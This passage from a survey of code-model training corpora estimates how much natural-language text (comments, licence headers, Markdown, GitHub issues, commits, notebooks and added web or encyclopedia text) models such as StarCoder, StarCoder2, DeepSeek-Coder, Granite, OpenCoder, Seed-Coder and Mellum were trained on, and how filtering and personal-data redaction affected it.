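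The filter still appears in an example for NVIDIA's current data-cleaning software, NeMo Curator, with the same limits of 1% and 80% for Python files. Such limits could change the proportion of comments in other corpora too, even when the developers' aim is better code. Li and colleagues describe no comment filter among the cleaning steps for StarCoder.

### How much comment text a corpus holds

No figure has been published for the share of comments in SantaCoder's corpus. If the filter's limits refer to comments as a share of the whole file, they guarantee only that each file is between 1% and 80% comments. Even a low share would be a lot of text, since a tenth of 236 billion tokens is nearly 24 billion.

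Arafat and Riehle (2009), in *The Commenting Practice of Open Source*, examined more than 5,000 active open-source projects and found that comments made up about 19% of non-blank lines on average. This figure is only a rough guide to a training corpus, because comment lines and code lines may differ in length and because the projects are not a sample of The Stack. Commenting habits also change over time, which Garavani (2026) studies in *Code Commenting Practices in Python Projects Across Development Eras* by comparing eight Python projects from the 2000s with eight from the 2020s. For ordinary program files, a comment share of 10% to 25% seems a reasonable guess.

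The average also includes a lot of repeated text. Many files begin with a licence notice, and the standard notice for the Apache licence, a common one on GitHub, is about 500 characters long. Java files in StarCoder's corpus average about 4,300 bytes, based on the file count and volume that Li and colleagues report, so this notice would make up about 12% of an average Java file. A file could therefore pass SantaCoder's 1% minimum on its licence notice alone, even if it had no comments describing the code.

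Removing near-duplicate files still leaves many copies of the same licence notice in a corpus. SantaCoder's final deduplication method compares overlapping groups of five words or symbols and treats files as near-duplicates if they share roughly 70% of these groups. Two different programs with the same licence notice usually fall well below that level, so both stay in the corpus. A model learns very little from the thousandth copy of a notice, but a count of comment tokens includes every copy and therefore overstates how much distinct prose the corpus contains.

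Some source files contain a lot of prose outside comments. The most important example in StarCoder's corpus is HTML, the format of web pages. An HTML file mixes formatting instructions with the text that visitors see, which a comment extractor misses. Li and colleagues kept HTML files only if visible text made up at least 20% of the file and was at least 100 characters long. This reduced the HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB, or 3.8% of the corpus. At least 6 GB of that should be visible text, though this would include lists of links and product names. Here too, a quality filter raised the proportion of human language, in this case because it required a minimum share of visible text.

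StarCoder's corpus also has about 7,800 files in "literate" versions of Haskell, Agda and CoffeeScript, in which ordinary text is the default and the programmer has to mark the code. Together the files are well under 0.1 GB, too little to affect the total.

### Subjects and languages

Most in-file prose describes either the code or the terms for using it. A docstring usually states what a function does, what inputs it needs and what it returns, as in the Dailymotion example. Comments inside a function tend to explain a particular step. Licence notices are legal English about copyright and liability. A model trained on these files learns from many short descriptions and instructions but from little conversation or storytelling. A corpus of tens of millions of files will include many programs about shops, hospitals and schools, but the SantaCoder and StarCoder papers do not measure how much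 the comments in those programs reveal about people.

The files also contain human languages other than English. Li and colleagues removed non-English issues from StarCoder's data because their method for finding people's names needed English text. They describe no such filter for source files, so comments in other languages presumably stayed in. The proportion of each human language is unknown for both corpora.

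Filters that ignore language can still affect some languages more than others. Ben Allal and colleagues tried removing files with few characters per token (below 2.5 for Python), because these were often poor quality. They warned that this might be biased against files with non-English comments. SantaCoder's tokenizer was trained on source code, so it has many tokens for common English words and presumably few for Chinese ones. A single Chinese character can take up to three tokens, which lowers the average for the whole file. They did not use this filter for the final SantaCoder corpus.

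Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the comments. They tested several models on ODEX, a set of 945 Python tasks with instructions in English, Spanish, Japanese or Russian. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Start | English | Spanish | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | Random weights | 37.7% | 32.1% | 28.1% | 36.9% |
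| CodeGen-Mono, 16 billion parameters | Weights trained on the Pile, then on code | 33.7% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 46.8% |

The tasks differ between languages, so scores are comparable between models within one language, but not across languages. SantaCoder did slightly better than the much larger CodeGen-Mono in English and Spanish, and about ten points worse in Japanese and Russian. One possible explanation is that SantaCoder's training files contained plenty of English comments but few in Japanese or Russian. Another is CodeGen-Mono's greater size, though it gave the model no advantage in English. A model may solve some tasks from the code and variable names in the instruction without understanding the sentence around them, so SantaCoder's 28% in Japanese doesn't prove that it learned Japanese.

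### Names, emails and other personal data

Comments often identify the people who wrote them. BigCode developed tools to find this personal information in The Stack and remove it before training, and its records are the best evidence of how much source files contain.

For StarCoder, Li and colleagues hired 1,399 crowd workers from 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, covering 31 programming languages. The workers marked 22,950 items. For names, usernames and email addresses, they also noted whether the item was in a licence header or was a placeholder, such as an invented address in an example.

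| Type | In a licence header | Placeholder | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 | 10,018 |
| Name | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 | 5,900 |
| Username | 503 | 328 | 780 | 1,611 |

More than half of the names and almost a third of the email addresses were in licence headers. The other 5,421 items were mainly IP addresses and ID numbers, with fewer passwords and access keys.

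An average of nearly two items of personal data per file would be a serious overestimate for the whole of The Stack. To get enough examples of rare types to train a detector, Li and colleagues chose about 7,100 of the files because automatic tools had already found likely personal data in them. They picked the rest at random.

In the earlier work on SantaCoder, Ben Allal and colleagues ran a detector for email addresses, internet addresses and access keys on all 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files. It reported at least one of these in 5.7% of the files. The rate was 8.1% for Python, 6.3% for Java and 3.5% for JavaScript, although the JavaScript files had already been through some filtering. The detector did not look for names, so the proportion of files with some personal detail must have been higher.

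SantaCoder's redaction relied mostly on fixed text patterns, such as characters on either side of an @ sign. In a test on 400 files, it found more than 90% of email addresses but only slightly over half of the access keys. It replaced each email address with five random characters followed by `@example.com`, and left names, usernames and passwords in place. The line "Copyright (c) 2021 Dana Whitlock" in the restaurant-bill file would have stayed, so SantaCoder could learn the names of many programmers from licence headers.

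Li and colleagues replaced the patterns with a small neural network trained on the crowd workers' annotations. They had considered keeping names in licence headers, since authors usually put them there voluntarily to receive credit, but the network was poor at telling those names from others, so they treated all names alike. In StarCoder's corpus, a placeholder would normally replace a name such as "Dana Whitlock" in a copyright line and leave the rest of the line intact.

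On test files the network found 97% of names, but about one in seven of the strings it marked as names were not names. To reduce such mistakes, Li and colleagues accepted a name only if it contained a space, so a comment such as "ask Dana before changing this" would keep its name. The network did worst on usernames, which it often confused with file paths and with Python syntax called decorators. About half of the strings it marked as usernames were not usernames, so Li and colleagues left usernames in the source files.

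## Documentation, issues, commits and notebooks from code repositories

BigCode trained SantaCoder only on source files in three programming languages. For StarCoderBase, Li and colleagues added documentation, web pages, issues, notebooks and commits, all from GitHub. These additions make up more than a quarter of StarCoderBase's corpus.

| Source | Number of items | Volume | Share of corpus | Human language in it |
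|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 21.0 million | 74.93 GB | 9.77% | Manuals and introductions to projects |
| Issues and pull requests | 30.9 million | 54.40 GB | 7.09% | Discussions |
| Commits | 7.7 million | 32.00 GB | 4.17% | Short descriptions of changes |
| HTML | 3.3 million | 29.36 GB | 3.83% | Visible text of web pages |
| Notebooks, in two forms | 1.6 million | 13.12 GB | 1.71% | Explanations between blocks of code |
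| TeX | 0.5 million | 5.20 GB | 0.68% | Papers and course notes |
| reStructuredText | 0.9 million | 3.32 GB | 0.43% | Manuals, often for Python projects |

The percentages are shares of about 767 GB. Li and colleagues report a total of 799 GB, but that figure appears to include all 64 GB of commits, while the percentages count only 32 GB. Markdown's share of 799 GB would be 9.4%. BigCode's *StarCoder Training Dataset*, the corpus's download page, lists 783 GB. That size is consistent with the same data, including 32 GB of commits, before the team reduced the weight of JSON, YAML and CSS, which hold mostly data or page styling. The page also lists about 250 billion tokens, so StarCoderBase's one trillion training tokens amount to about four epochs.

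### Markdown as a programming language

Markdown uses ordinary characters for formatting, such as a `#` before a heading. Many repositories have a file called `README.md`, which GitHub displays on the project's front page. A README for the restaurant-bill program might look like this:

```
# Split Bill

Divides a restaurant bill evenly and rounds up to the next cent.

    pip install split-bill

If one guest had the lobster, agree on a fair split before you use this.
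```

Markdown is one of the 86 "programming languages" in StarCoder's corpus, although computers don't execute it. The Stack assigns files to languages by file extension, so any file ending in `.md` counts as Markdown, whatever it contains. According to *The Stack*, BigCode's page for the dataset, its list of languages grew from 30 to 358. For StarCoder, Li and colleagues kept some small but popular languages and every language with more than 500 MB of data, a threshold Markdown exceeded by a factor of about 150.

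The team then asked volunteers to check samples of files from 300 extensions and confirm that they looked like normal code written by people, not text, data or machine-generated lines. It dropped 36 extensions after this check but kept Markdown. The corpus has no category for plain text, so a manual was apparently included if saved as `README.md` but not as `README.txt`.

StarCoderBase's training data included 75 GB of Markdown, more than any other language except Java, and 60 GB of Python. The filters removed 98% of the JSON, 80% of the HTML and more than half of the JavaScript but less than 1% of the Markdown. As a result, Markdown's share of the files rose from about 6% to about 11%, calculated from the volumes that Li and colleagues list for each language. SantaCoder's comment filter, which was also meant to improve the code, raised the proportion of prose too.

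Documentation also gives a model longer stretches of connected language than comments do. Most comments explain one line or one function, whereas a README can explain a problem, a solution and its limits over several paragraphs. The average Markdown file in the corpus is about 3,600 bytes, or around 600 words if it were all English. Some of the text is code samples, commands, tables and links, but Li and colleagues don't measure how much.

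Developers also use Markdown for project rules, such as codes of conduct and guides for new contributors. Many projects copy these from a standard template. Removing near-duplicates works better here than for licence headers, because the copied text fills the whole file.

Li and colleagues formatted the files in their language categories in the same way, presumably including Markdown. They put the repository's name, the file's name and the repository's approximate number of stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) before the text, each with a probability of 20%. They also rearranged half of the files so that a passage from the middle came last, which teaches a model to fill a gap using the text on both sides. In a manual, the missing passage could be a sentence or a paragraph of English.

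TeX and reStructuredText add 8.5 GB of documents. TeX is a typesetting language for scientific writing, so its files contain many formulas and formatting commands alongside the prose.

### Web pages with enough visible text

Code corpora contain HTML because developers often keep websites and automatically generated manuals in their repositories. To remove pages that consist mostly of standard markup and links, Li and colleagues required at least 20% of an HTML file to be visible text. This rule reduced 9.5 million files to 3.3 million.

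The rule favours prose because it keeps pages based on how much of their content a visitor can read. For example, if a login form and a tutorial each have 10,000 characters, the form might have 300 visible characters and fall far below the limit, while the tutorial has 4,000 and passes easily. Removing the form raises visible text from 21.5% of the total to 40%.

The filter also discards some prose, since a page with 1,900 visible characters out of 10,000 fails. A page that passes can still be up to 80% markup.

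### Conversations with numbered speakers

GitHub users open issues to report faults or request features. They open pull requests to propose changes to the code, and other people discuss whether to accept them. Li and colleagues used the discussions from both, grouped as "GitHub issues", and cleaned them much more heavily than the Markdown.

They first deleted text that email programs add when users reply by email, such as "Reply to this email directly". They also deleted issues with messages under 200 characters and shortened very long comments to 100 lines by cutting from the middle. This step removed 18% of the volume.

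Next they removed comments by bots, programs that post messages such as test results. They identified bots by username, using a list of known accounts and fragments such as "[bot]", "jenkins" and the ending "-ci", so they would have missed a bot with an ordinary username. Bots accounted for 17% of all events in the threads, and 14.7% of the issues were empty after the b
ots' comments were removed.

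Li and colleagues then used the number of participants as a sign of quality. They kept conversations between two or more users, but kept single-user threads only if the comments totaled fewer than 7,000 characters and the thread had no more than ten events. These rules removed another 14% of issues. Only about 4% of threads exceeded 7,000 characters, so most single-user threads probably met the length limit. The corpus therefore includes an unknown share of reports that no one answered.

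Finally, they used a language-identification program to remove non-English threads, to suit the name detector described earlier. About 30.9 million threads remained, averaging 1,760 bytes, or around 300 words, including error logs and code that people pasted into their messages.

The team tried to hide the speakers' identities while preserving who said what. They put a label before each comment with the speaker's number in that thread, such as `username_1` for the second participant, and masked participants' usernames inside the messages. They used fixed text patterns to find email addresses, access keys and internet addresses, and the neural network from the previous section to find names.

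Suppose a user called `priya88` reports that a restaurant-bill program charges her group a cent too much, and Dana, who maintains it, replies that the program rounds up on purpose. In the training text, each of Priya's comments begins with `username_0` and each of Dana's with `username_1`. Any mention of `priya88` in Dana's reply is removed. "Thanks, Dana" would probably stay, because the detector accepted only names that contain a space. Usernames of people who were mentioned but didn't comment also stay.

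Each thread in the training text starts with a marker and the title, followed by the comments in order, with a marker between them. If someone closed the issue, another marker records this. To predict the next comment well, a model has to use the speaker labels. After Dana's question, for example, a comment by `username_0` is likely to contain an answer, and one by a third person may report the same fault.

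Issues are the only large part of the corpus that consists mainly of people responding to one another. The threads are nearly always about software, but they contain requests, refusals, complaints, thanks and attempts to change someone's mind. Kumar and Garrabrant would presumably want to keep such material away from a system meant to know little about people. Issues make up 7.09% of the corpus by volume, which would be about 70 billion of StarCoderBase's trillion training tokens if a gigabyte of discussion yields as many tokens as a gigabyte of code.

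Li and colleagues report one informal observation that the model could hold a conversation. When they gave it a prompt from the AI company Anthropic containing sample dialogues between a person and an assistant, it became, to their surprise, a "somewhat capable yet brittle technical assistant", although they had not trained it to follow instructions. They also suggest using the issue format to make it answer technical questions. They don't compare it with a model trained without issues, so the ability could also have come from the Markdown or the sample dialogues.

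### Commit messages and notebook text

A commit is a saved change to a project, with a short message from its author such as "Fix rounding for large groups". Li and colleagues started with about 4 TB of commits that each changed a single file. They sampled half of the files, then removed commits that had no message or looked automatic, along with some of the very small and very large changes. In the training text, the code before the change comes first, then the message, then the code after the change. This order lets a user prompt the finished model with some code and an instruction in English to generate the edited version.

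The team included the whole file only 20% of the time and otherwise used up to 32 lines around the change, so that the model would spend less of its training on copying. If they had always included the whole file, most of each example would have been unchanged code.

Commits still contain very little prose for their size. The 7.7 million examples average about 8,300 bytes each. If the average message were 100 characters long, messages would make up about 1.2% of the commit data and 0.05% of the whole corpus. Comments in the surrounding code would add more prose, but many appear twice, once in each version of the code.

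The full commit dataset was 64 GB, but its weight in the corpus was 32 GB. Li and colleagues say they sampled sources in proportion to their volume, except for JSON, YAML and CSS, and don't explain why they halved the commits' weight.

The notebooks in this corpus are Jupyter notebooks, documents that alternate between text, code and the code's output. Data analysts and teachers often use them. A notebook might contain a paragraph on why an average can mislead, then a few lines of Python, then the resulting table.

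Li and colleagues converted the notebooks in two ways. For one version, they used the program Jupytext to turn each notebook into an ordinary script, where text normally becomes comments. Of the scripts they initially collected, 97% were in Python. For the other, they kept the sequence of text, code and output, with markers between the parts. This version included only notebooks explicitly labelled as Python, and they merged neighbouring blocks of the same kind so that each explanation came directly before the code it described. They call each explanation and its code a natural instruction pair.

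Cleaning left 914,000 scripts and about 669,000 notebooks in the second form. Both sets came from the same collection, so many explanations probably occur twice in the corpus. Notebook text is closer to a textbook than most comments are, but notebooks make up only 1.71% of the corpus, and part of that is code and output.

### "Roughly 20%" and its four parts

Li and colleagues write that roughly 20% of StarCoderBase's training tokens are natural language. They list 10% Markdown, 7% issues, 4% HTML and 2% notebooks, which add up to 23%, or 22.4% using the unrounded shares from their data table. StarCoderBase was trained on a trillion tokens, counting repeats, so the difference between 20% and 23% is 30 billion tokens.

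They describe these figures as shares of tokens, but the numbers match the shares of gigabytes. The two shares would be equal only if the tokenizer produced as many tokens per gigabyte of English as per gigabyte of code.

The figure also counts entire sources, so a shell command in a README and a formatting instruction in a web page count as natural language, while a comment in a Python file counts as code. TeX, reStructuredText and commit messages are not on the list either. "Roughly 20%" is therefore the share of the corpus that came from four prose-heavy sources, and the share of prose itself could be higher or lower.

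### Pull requests and documentation in The Stack v2

The Stack v2, the second version of BigCode's dataset, supplied the code for StarCoder2, a family of models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). The largest model's training data had 913 billion distinct tokens, more than three times as many as StarCoder's.

| Part of the corpus for the 15-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Share |
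|---|---|---|
| Source files, including Markdown and HTML | 775.5 billion | 84.9% |
| Jupyter notebooks, in two forms | 31.0 billion | 3.4% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 billion | 2.1% |
| Issues | 11.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Kaggle notebooks | 1.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Documentation | 1.6 billion | 0.2% |

The remaining 8% consists mainly of text from outside repositories, such as Wikipedia and arXiv papers.

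Lozhkov and colleagues replaced sorting by file extension with a language classifier based on GitHub's detection software. For the two smaller models, they selected 17 programming languages and added Markdown, this time deliberately, along with HTML, reStructuredText and other formats they associate with documentation. They also included plain text files whose names suggested notes or a README, which filled the gap left by the first corpus.

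The paper reports keeping 254 GB of Markdown but cutting HTML to 100 GB, because Markdown was expected to contain more documentation and HTML to consist mostly of ordinary web pages. Markdown is the largest of the 32 popular languages in the paper's table at 244 GB, ahead of C++ at 211 GB. Java and JavaScript were limited to 200 GB each, but Markdown was not reduced in the same way.

Issues shrank from about 7% of the first corpus by volume to 1.2% of the second by tokens, partly because pull requests became a separate source. Without pull requests there were fewer bots to remove, and the bot filter eliminated only 3% of issues. The rules on the number of participants had a much larger effect than before, removing 38% of the remaining issues. The issues also went through near-duplicate removal, which the StarCoder team had skipped. Lozhkov and colleagues don't mention an English-only filter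 in their summary of the cleaning steps, so some threads in other languages may have stayed.

The new pull-request data includes the proposed code as well as the discussion. The team started with about 300 million pull requests and removed those that came from bots, had very short titles or descriptions, or never received approval. They also kept only some of the requests from projects that had many. This left 3.3 million requests of up to 100,000 characters each.

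The text of each pull request begins with the title, the author's description and the affected code. General comments, reviewers' verdicts and remarks about particular lines follow, with speakers numbered as in the issues. If someone closed the request, the text also records whether the change went into the project. A model trained on this data can learn how criticism leads to revised code. But Lozhkov and colleagues excluded requests that no one approved or merged, so the model trains on many discussions that ended in agreement and few in which a proposal failed.

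Kaggle is a website where people share and compete on data-analysis problems. The team began with 3.6 million notebooks from the site. After initial cleaning, they removed 78% of the remaining notebooks as near-duplicates, which left about 580,000. To 42% of these, they added the title and description of the dataset that the notebook analysed, so a notebook about house prices, for example, would include a plain-English description of its data.

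The documentation came largely from outside GitHub. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered manuals from software catalogues and programming websites and extracted text from 3,541 free programming books, in languages including English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Together these total 1.6 billion tokens, which is less than 0.2% of the corpus and far less than the READMEs and other Markdown files in ordinary repositories supplied.

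There is no separate set of commits in the StarCoder2 corpus. Its examples of code changes with explanations come from the pull requests.

### The Stack v3 without conversations

In 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets and helps lead BigCode, released *The Stack v3*. Hugging Face says the full collection contains more than 110 TB of files from 224 million repositories. It also prepared a smaller subset for training, which it says contains 15.9 TB in 713 languages, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, and reflects GitHub as of August 2025.

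Despite its size, the new dataset has fewer kinds of natural-language text than the StarCoder2 corpus. Hugging Face limits the release to source code and Jupyter notebooks and leaves out issues, pull requests, Kaggle notebooks and separately collected documentation. The news report *Fresh Data for Coding Models* gives the same scope. The crawler saved only the latest state of each repository, so the dataset has no commit histories. It records the number of open issues for each project but none of their text.

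| Source | StarCoder corpus | StarCoder2 corpus | The Stack v3 training subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pull requests | Discussion only | Discussion and code changes | No |
| Commits | Yes | No separate set | No |
| Jupyter notebooks | Yes, some with output | Yes, some with output | Yes, without output |
| Separately collected manuals | No | Yes | No |

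The training subset still includes Markdown files because they are part of the repositories. StarCoder's HTML rule still applies. Hugging Face also limits the total volume of HTML, XML, JSON and JavaScript, but doesn't list Markdown among the limited formats. Most of the natural language in the dataset is English.

A model trained from random weights on this subset alone would therefore learn from manuals and comments but from very little conversation. Comparing it with a similar model that also trained on issues could help show what a model learns from the discussions. Developers can combine The Stack v3 with any other text, so readers can't tell from the dataset's name whether a model trained on conversations.

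The date of the crawl creates another difficulty. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that GitHub in 2025 held substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped to write. The same is presumably true of comments and READMEs, since coding assistants produce those too. Many of these assistants are built on web-trained models, so a new model could start from random weights, train only on repositories and still learn some of its English from text that a web-trained model wrote. StarCoder's data, collected in 2022, probably contains much less such text.

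## Text added from outside repositories

Many developers of code models trained from scratch added forum posts, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles or web pages, usually to help the model understand requests or reason better. Some of this text is unrelated to software, so it could teach a model things that comments and manuals rarely mention.

### DeepSeek-Coder

The first DeepSeek-Coder models were trained on 2 trillion tokens each. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the mix as 87% source code, 10% English text related to code and 3% Chinese text unrelated to code.

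The English text came from Markdown files on GitHub and from Stack Exchange. Guo and colleagues included it to help the model better understand programming concepts and handle tasks such as using a library or fixing a bug. They added the Chinese articles to improve the model's Chinese.

If these percentages apply to the training tokens, each model processed 200 billion tokens of English text and 60 billion of Chinese articles. For comparison, the English Wikipedia in StarCoder2's corpus has about 6 billion tokens. The 60 billion Chinese tokens probably include repeats, but that is still a lot of ordinary prose for a code model. Guo and colleagues call the articles high-quality but don't describe their subjects.

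They also don't say which Stack Exchange sites they used. The largest, Stack Overflow, is for programmers, but others cover cooking, parenting and personal finance, so the "code-related" English text may be mostly, rather than entirely, about code.

The 87% classed as code also includes some prose. Guo and colleagues list the size on disk of each language in the code part, which totals 798 GB.

| Format | Volume | Share of the code part |
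|---|---|---|
| HTML | 30.05 GB | 3.77% |
| TeX | 20.46 GB | 2.56% |
| Jupyter notebooks | 14.38 GB | 1.80% |
| RMarkdown, which mixes text with code for statistics | 6.83 GB | 0.86% |

Together these formats make up 9% of the "source code". Ordinary Markdown is not on the list because DeepSeek counted it as English text. BigCode counted it as a programming language for StarCoder, so the same README would raise the natural language share of DeepSeek's corpus but the code share of StarCoder's.

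Guo and colleagues give no unit for the 87%, 10% and 3%. At 3 to 3.5 bytes per token, 798 GB of code is about 230 to 270 billion tokens, while 87% of the training tokens is 1.74 trillion. DeepSeek must have repeated the code about six to eight times to reach that total. If it repeated the prose more or less often than the code, the percentages apply to the training mix but not to the stored corpus.

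### Stack Overflow, arXiv and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is a popular addition because its posts combine code with explanations. InCoder's training data included Stack Overflow posts, although the Code Llama paper lists it among models trained on code only.

Lozhkov and colleagues added Stack Overflow and three other large sources from outside repositories to StarCoder2's training data, choosing the mix according to the size of the model.

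| Source | Distinct tokens | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a collection of scientific papers | 30.3 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenWebMath, web pages about mathematics | 14.4 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| English Wikipedia | 6.1 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the model's distinct tokens | | Under 2% | About 9% | About 7% |

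Lozhkov and colleagues reasoned that a small model has limited capacity and should therefore train on less varied data. They cited research on multilingual models, in which languages compete for capacity. The 7-billion-parameter model's training data nevertheless has the highest share of outside text. It included the same four outside sources as the largest model's data, but its code covered far fewer programming languages, so the corpus was smaller.

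The team trained the three StarCoder2 models for about 5.0, 5.3 and 4.5 epochs, from smallest to largest. If it repeated every source equally, the models processed roughly 50, 325 and 275 billion tokens from these four sources. StarCoder2 also trained on 5.8 billion tokens from small mathematics and coding datasets, but these contain mostly exercises and solutions.

Stack Overflow needed the most cleaning. Lozhkov and colleagues first dropped questions with fewer than three answers. They then found many mismatched questions and answers, which they blamed on format errors in the downloaded data. To detect the mismatches, they trained a small classifier. They had a chat version of Llama 2 rate 20,000 pairs, used the best 10,000 as good examples, and made bad examples by attaching the remaining answers to unrelated questions. The classifier then scored all the posts, and the team removed questions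 whose answers scored poorly on average, leaving about 11.4 million questions.

In the training text, each question is followed by its answers in random order, with speakers numbered as in the GitHub issues. The text also includes each answer's vote count and marks the selected answer, if there is one, so a model can learn which explanations programmers preferred.

### Granite and the last 500 billion tokens

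IBM added most of its natural language near the end of training. In *Granite Code Models*, Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) describe four models with 3, 8, 20 and 34 billion parameters and a two-phase training process. The first phase, which they call "code only", lasted 4 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 3 trillion for the 20-billion-parameter model. In the second phase, all four models trained on another 500 billion tokens, 80% code and 20% language data.

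The language data came from Stack Exchange, general web pages, mathematical websites, arXiv and Wikipedia. It also included FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and HelpSteer, a dataset for training helpful assistants. Because of these two datasets, even the "base" models, which IBM had not yet tuned to follow instructions, had trained on some instructions and answers. Mishra and colleagues expected the language data to improve reasoning and problem solving, which they consider essential for writing code.

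The 20% amounts to 100 billion tokens, or about 2.2% of all the pretraining for the two smaller models and 2.9% for the 20-billion-parameter model. These two percentages are comparable to DeepSeek-Coder's 13%, which also covers the whole of training. But they may understate the influence of the language data, because IBM trained the models on it last and raised the learning rate again for that phase.

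The "code only" phase also included prose, since its sources included GitHub issues. IBM removed files with too many hateful, abusive or profane words, counting those in comments as well.

IBM built the 34-billion-parameter model from its 20-billion-parameter model instead of starting from random weights. It took the smaller model after 1.6 trillion tokens of training, duplicated it, removed some layers from each copy and joined the copies into a deeper network. It then trained this network on another 1.4 trillion tokens of code before the second phase. IBM had trained the inherited weights only on its own code data, so the larger model did not start from a model trained on general web data.

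### Choosing web pages that resemble programming text

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains many programming tutorials and discussions, but they make up only a small part of it. Developers therefore train a classifier to find them. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used this method in *OpenCoder* for a family of code models trained from scratch.

They began with 500,000 pages that a language-model-based method had picked out as good examples of code-related text. They used these to train fastText, a simple classifier that is fast enough for billions of pages. FastText gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector, and averages the vectors of all the tokens on a page. In its basic form, it then calculates

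$$P(\text{code-related}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + b\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, *v* is the vector of each token, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vectors and weights until the example pages score high and other pages score low. Tokens such as "Python" and "compile" raise the score, while tokens that are common on unrelated pages lower it.

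Huang and colleagues then looked for pages that the classifier might have missed. If it had selected more than 10% of a website's pages, they treated the site as code-related and marked by hand which of its addresses led to relevant content. They added the missed pages from those addresses to the examples and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, they applied the same method to other web collections.

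The classifier scores each page as a whole, so all the text on a selected page enters the corpus. If a programmer's blog post about burnout mentions failed builds, a Python migration and a new baby, the technical words could raise the score enough for the page to pass, and the model would also train on the passages about exhaustion and family life. A recipe would probably be excluded unless it appeared on a page about a cooking app.

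Marking web addresses by hand can bring more natural language into the training data. The list for Chinese websites covers all of cnblogs.com, a blogging site popular with developers, as well as a Linux forum and the articles on an AI news site. Developers' blogs and forums contain career advice, arguments and jokes alongside code.

The resulting dataset, RefineCode, has about 960 billion tokens, of which 74 billion (7.7%) come from these web collections. Before training, Huang and colleagues reduced the amount of Java and HTML, which left about 730 billion tokens. If they kept all the web text, its share rose to about 10%. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on another code model, also describes OpenCoder's training data as 90% raw code and 10% code-related web data.

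Another classifier found 178 GB of code-related writing in GitHub text files. Huang and colleagues don't list this writing separately in the composition of RefineCode, so some of the "raw code" may be prose from these files.

OpenCoder's 8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected web pages, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model did not, because the data wasn't ready in time. Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the pages, since they also differ in size and length of training.

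### Seed-Coder and its false positives

ByteDance released Seed-Coder, a code model with about 8 billion parameters, in 2025. Its report describes pretraining from the first token and names no parent model, so the model very probably started from random weights. ByteDance trained it on 6 trillion tokens. The first trillion came from web pages related to code or mathematics, and the next 4 trillion were selected code. The last trillion was high-quality data and long documents, including some web pages. At least a sixth of the tokens therefore came from the web, though many of those pages contain code.

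ByteDance handled pages with explicit code markup separately and used a fastText classifier to search the rest. It reports that on its test pages, the classifier found 99% of the relevant pages (recall), and 45% of the pages it selected were relevant (precision). At these rates, a classifier would select about 220 pages for every 100 code-related ones, and about 121 of those 220 would not be code-related.

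A language model then scored the selected pages for quality, which should have removed some of the errors. But it gave high scores to online shops, pages about colours and documentation sites because of their tidy formatting, and low scores to forums even when their content was valuable. ByteDance therefore set different thresholds and sampling rates for each kind of website. This probably reduced the number of shop pages and let in more forum discussions, but the report does not give the final proportions. The finished web corpus had about 1.2 trillion tokens.

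Another filter may have increased the amount of natural language in the code files. To choose high-quality code for the last stage, ByteDance trained classifiers partly on negative examples that looked good but had no comments or docstrings, so the classifiers should favour commented files. ByteDance also acknowledges that extensive comments might dilute the code and make the model worse at programming.

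### The two versions of Mellum

*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data for the first Mellum, JetBrains' code-completion model, as several public code datasets, including The Stack and StarCoder's data, plus Wikipedia. JetBrains added Wikipedia for general knowledge and basic language understanding, so that the model would be better at completing comments and strings, which can include English.

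Wikipedia's share of the roughly 4 trillion training tokens is not reported. If the English edition was used and contained 6 billion tokens, one pass over it would be 0.15% of the total and ten passes would be 1.5%. The manuals and issues in the code datasets could easily have supplied more prose than that.

Mellum 2 is a much more general model. JetBrains' announcement, *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026), describes it as trained from scratch and able to handle both natural language and code. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* by Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describes a training data mix that changes over three phases.

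| Phase | Tokens | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 trillion | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 trillion | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.69 trillion | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| All, weighted by tokens | 10.65 trillion | 56% | 34% | 10% |

More than half of Mellum 2's training tokens came from the web and general-knowledge category, although its last training phase alone would make it look like a code model. The code category also includes explanations, summaries, task descriptions and web pages that contain code. Source files from repositories supplied about 958 billion tokens over three passes, which is 27% of the code category and 9% of all pretraining. Mellum 2 was trained from scratch, but this mix makes it of little use for studying what a code corpus teaches by itself.

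### The same stage and unit for each model

The shares below are percentages of training tokens, counting repeated tokens each time, and cover all of pretraining except any short final stage. For StarCoder2, the calculation assumes that BigCode repeated every source equally. For DeepSeek-Coder, it assumes that the published percentages describe the training tokens.

| Model | Text counted | Share as published or at one stage | Share of pretraining tokens |
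|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | Markdown, Stack Exchange and Chinese articles | 13% | 13% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | Stack Overflow | Under 2% of distinct tokens | Under 2% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | Stack Overflow, arXiv, OpenWebMath and Wikipedia | About 9% of distinct tokens | About 9% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | The same four sources | About 7% of distinct tokens | About 7% |
| Granite, 3 and 8 billion | Language data | 20% of the second phase | 2.2% |
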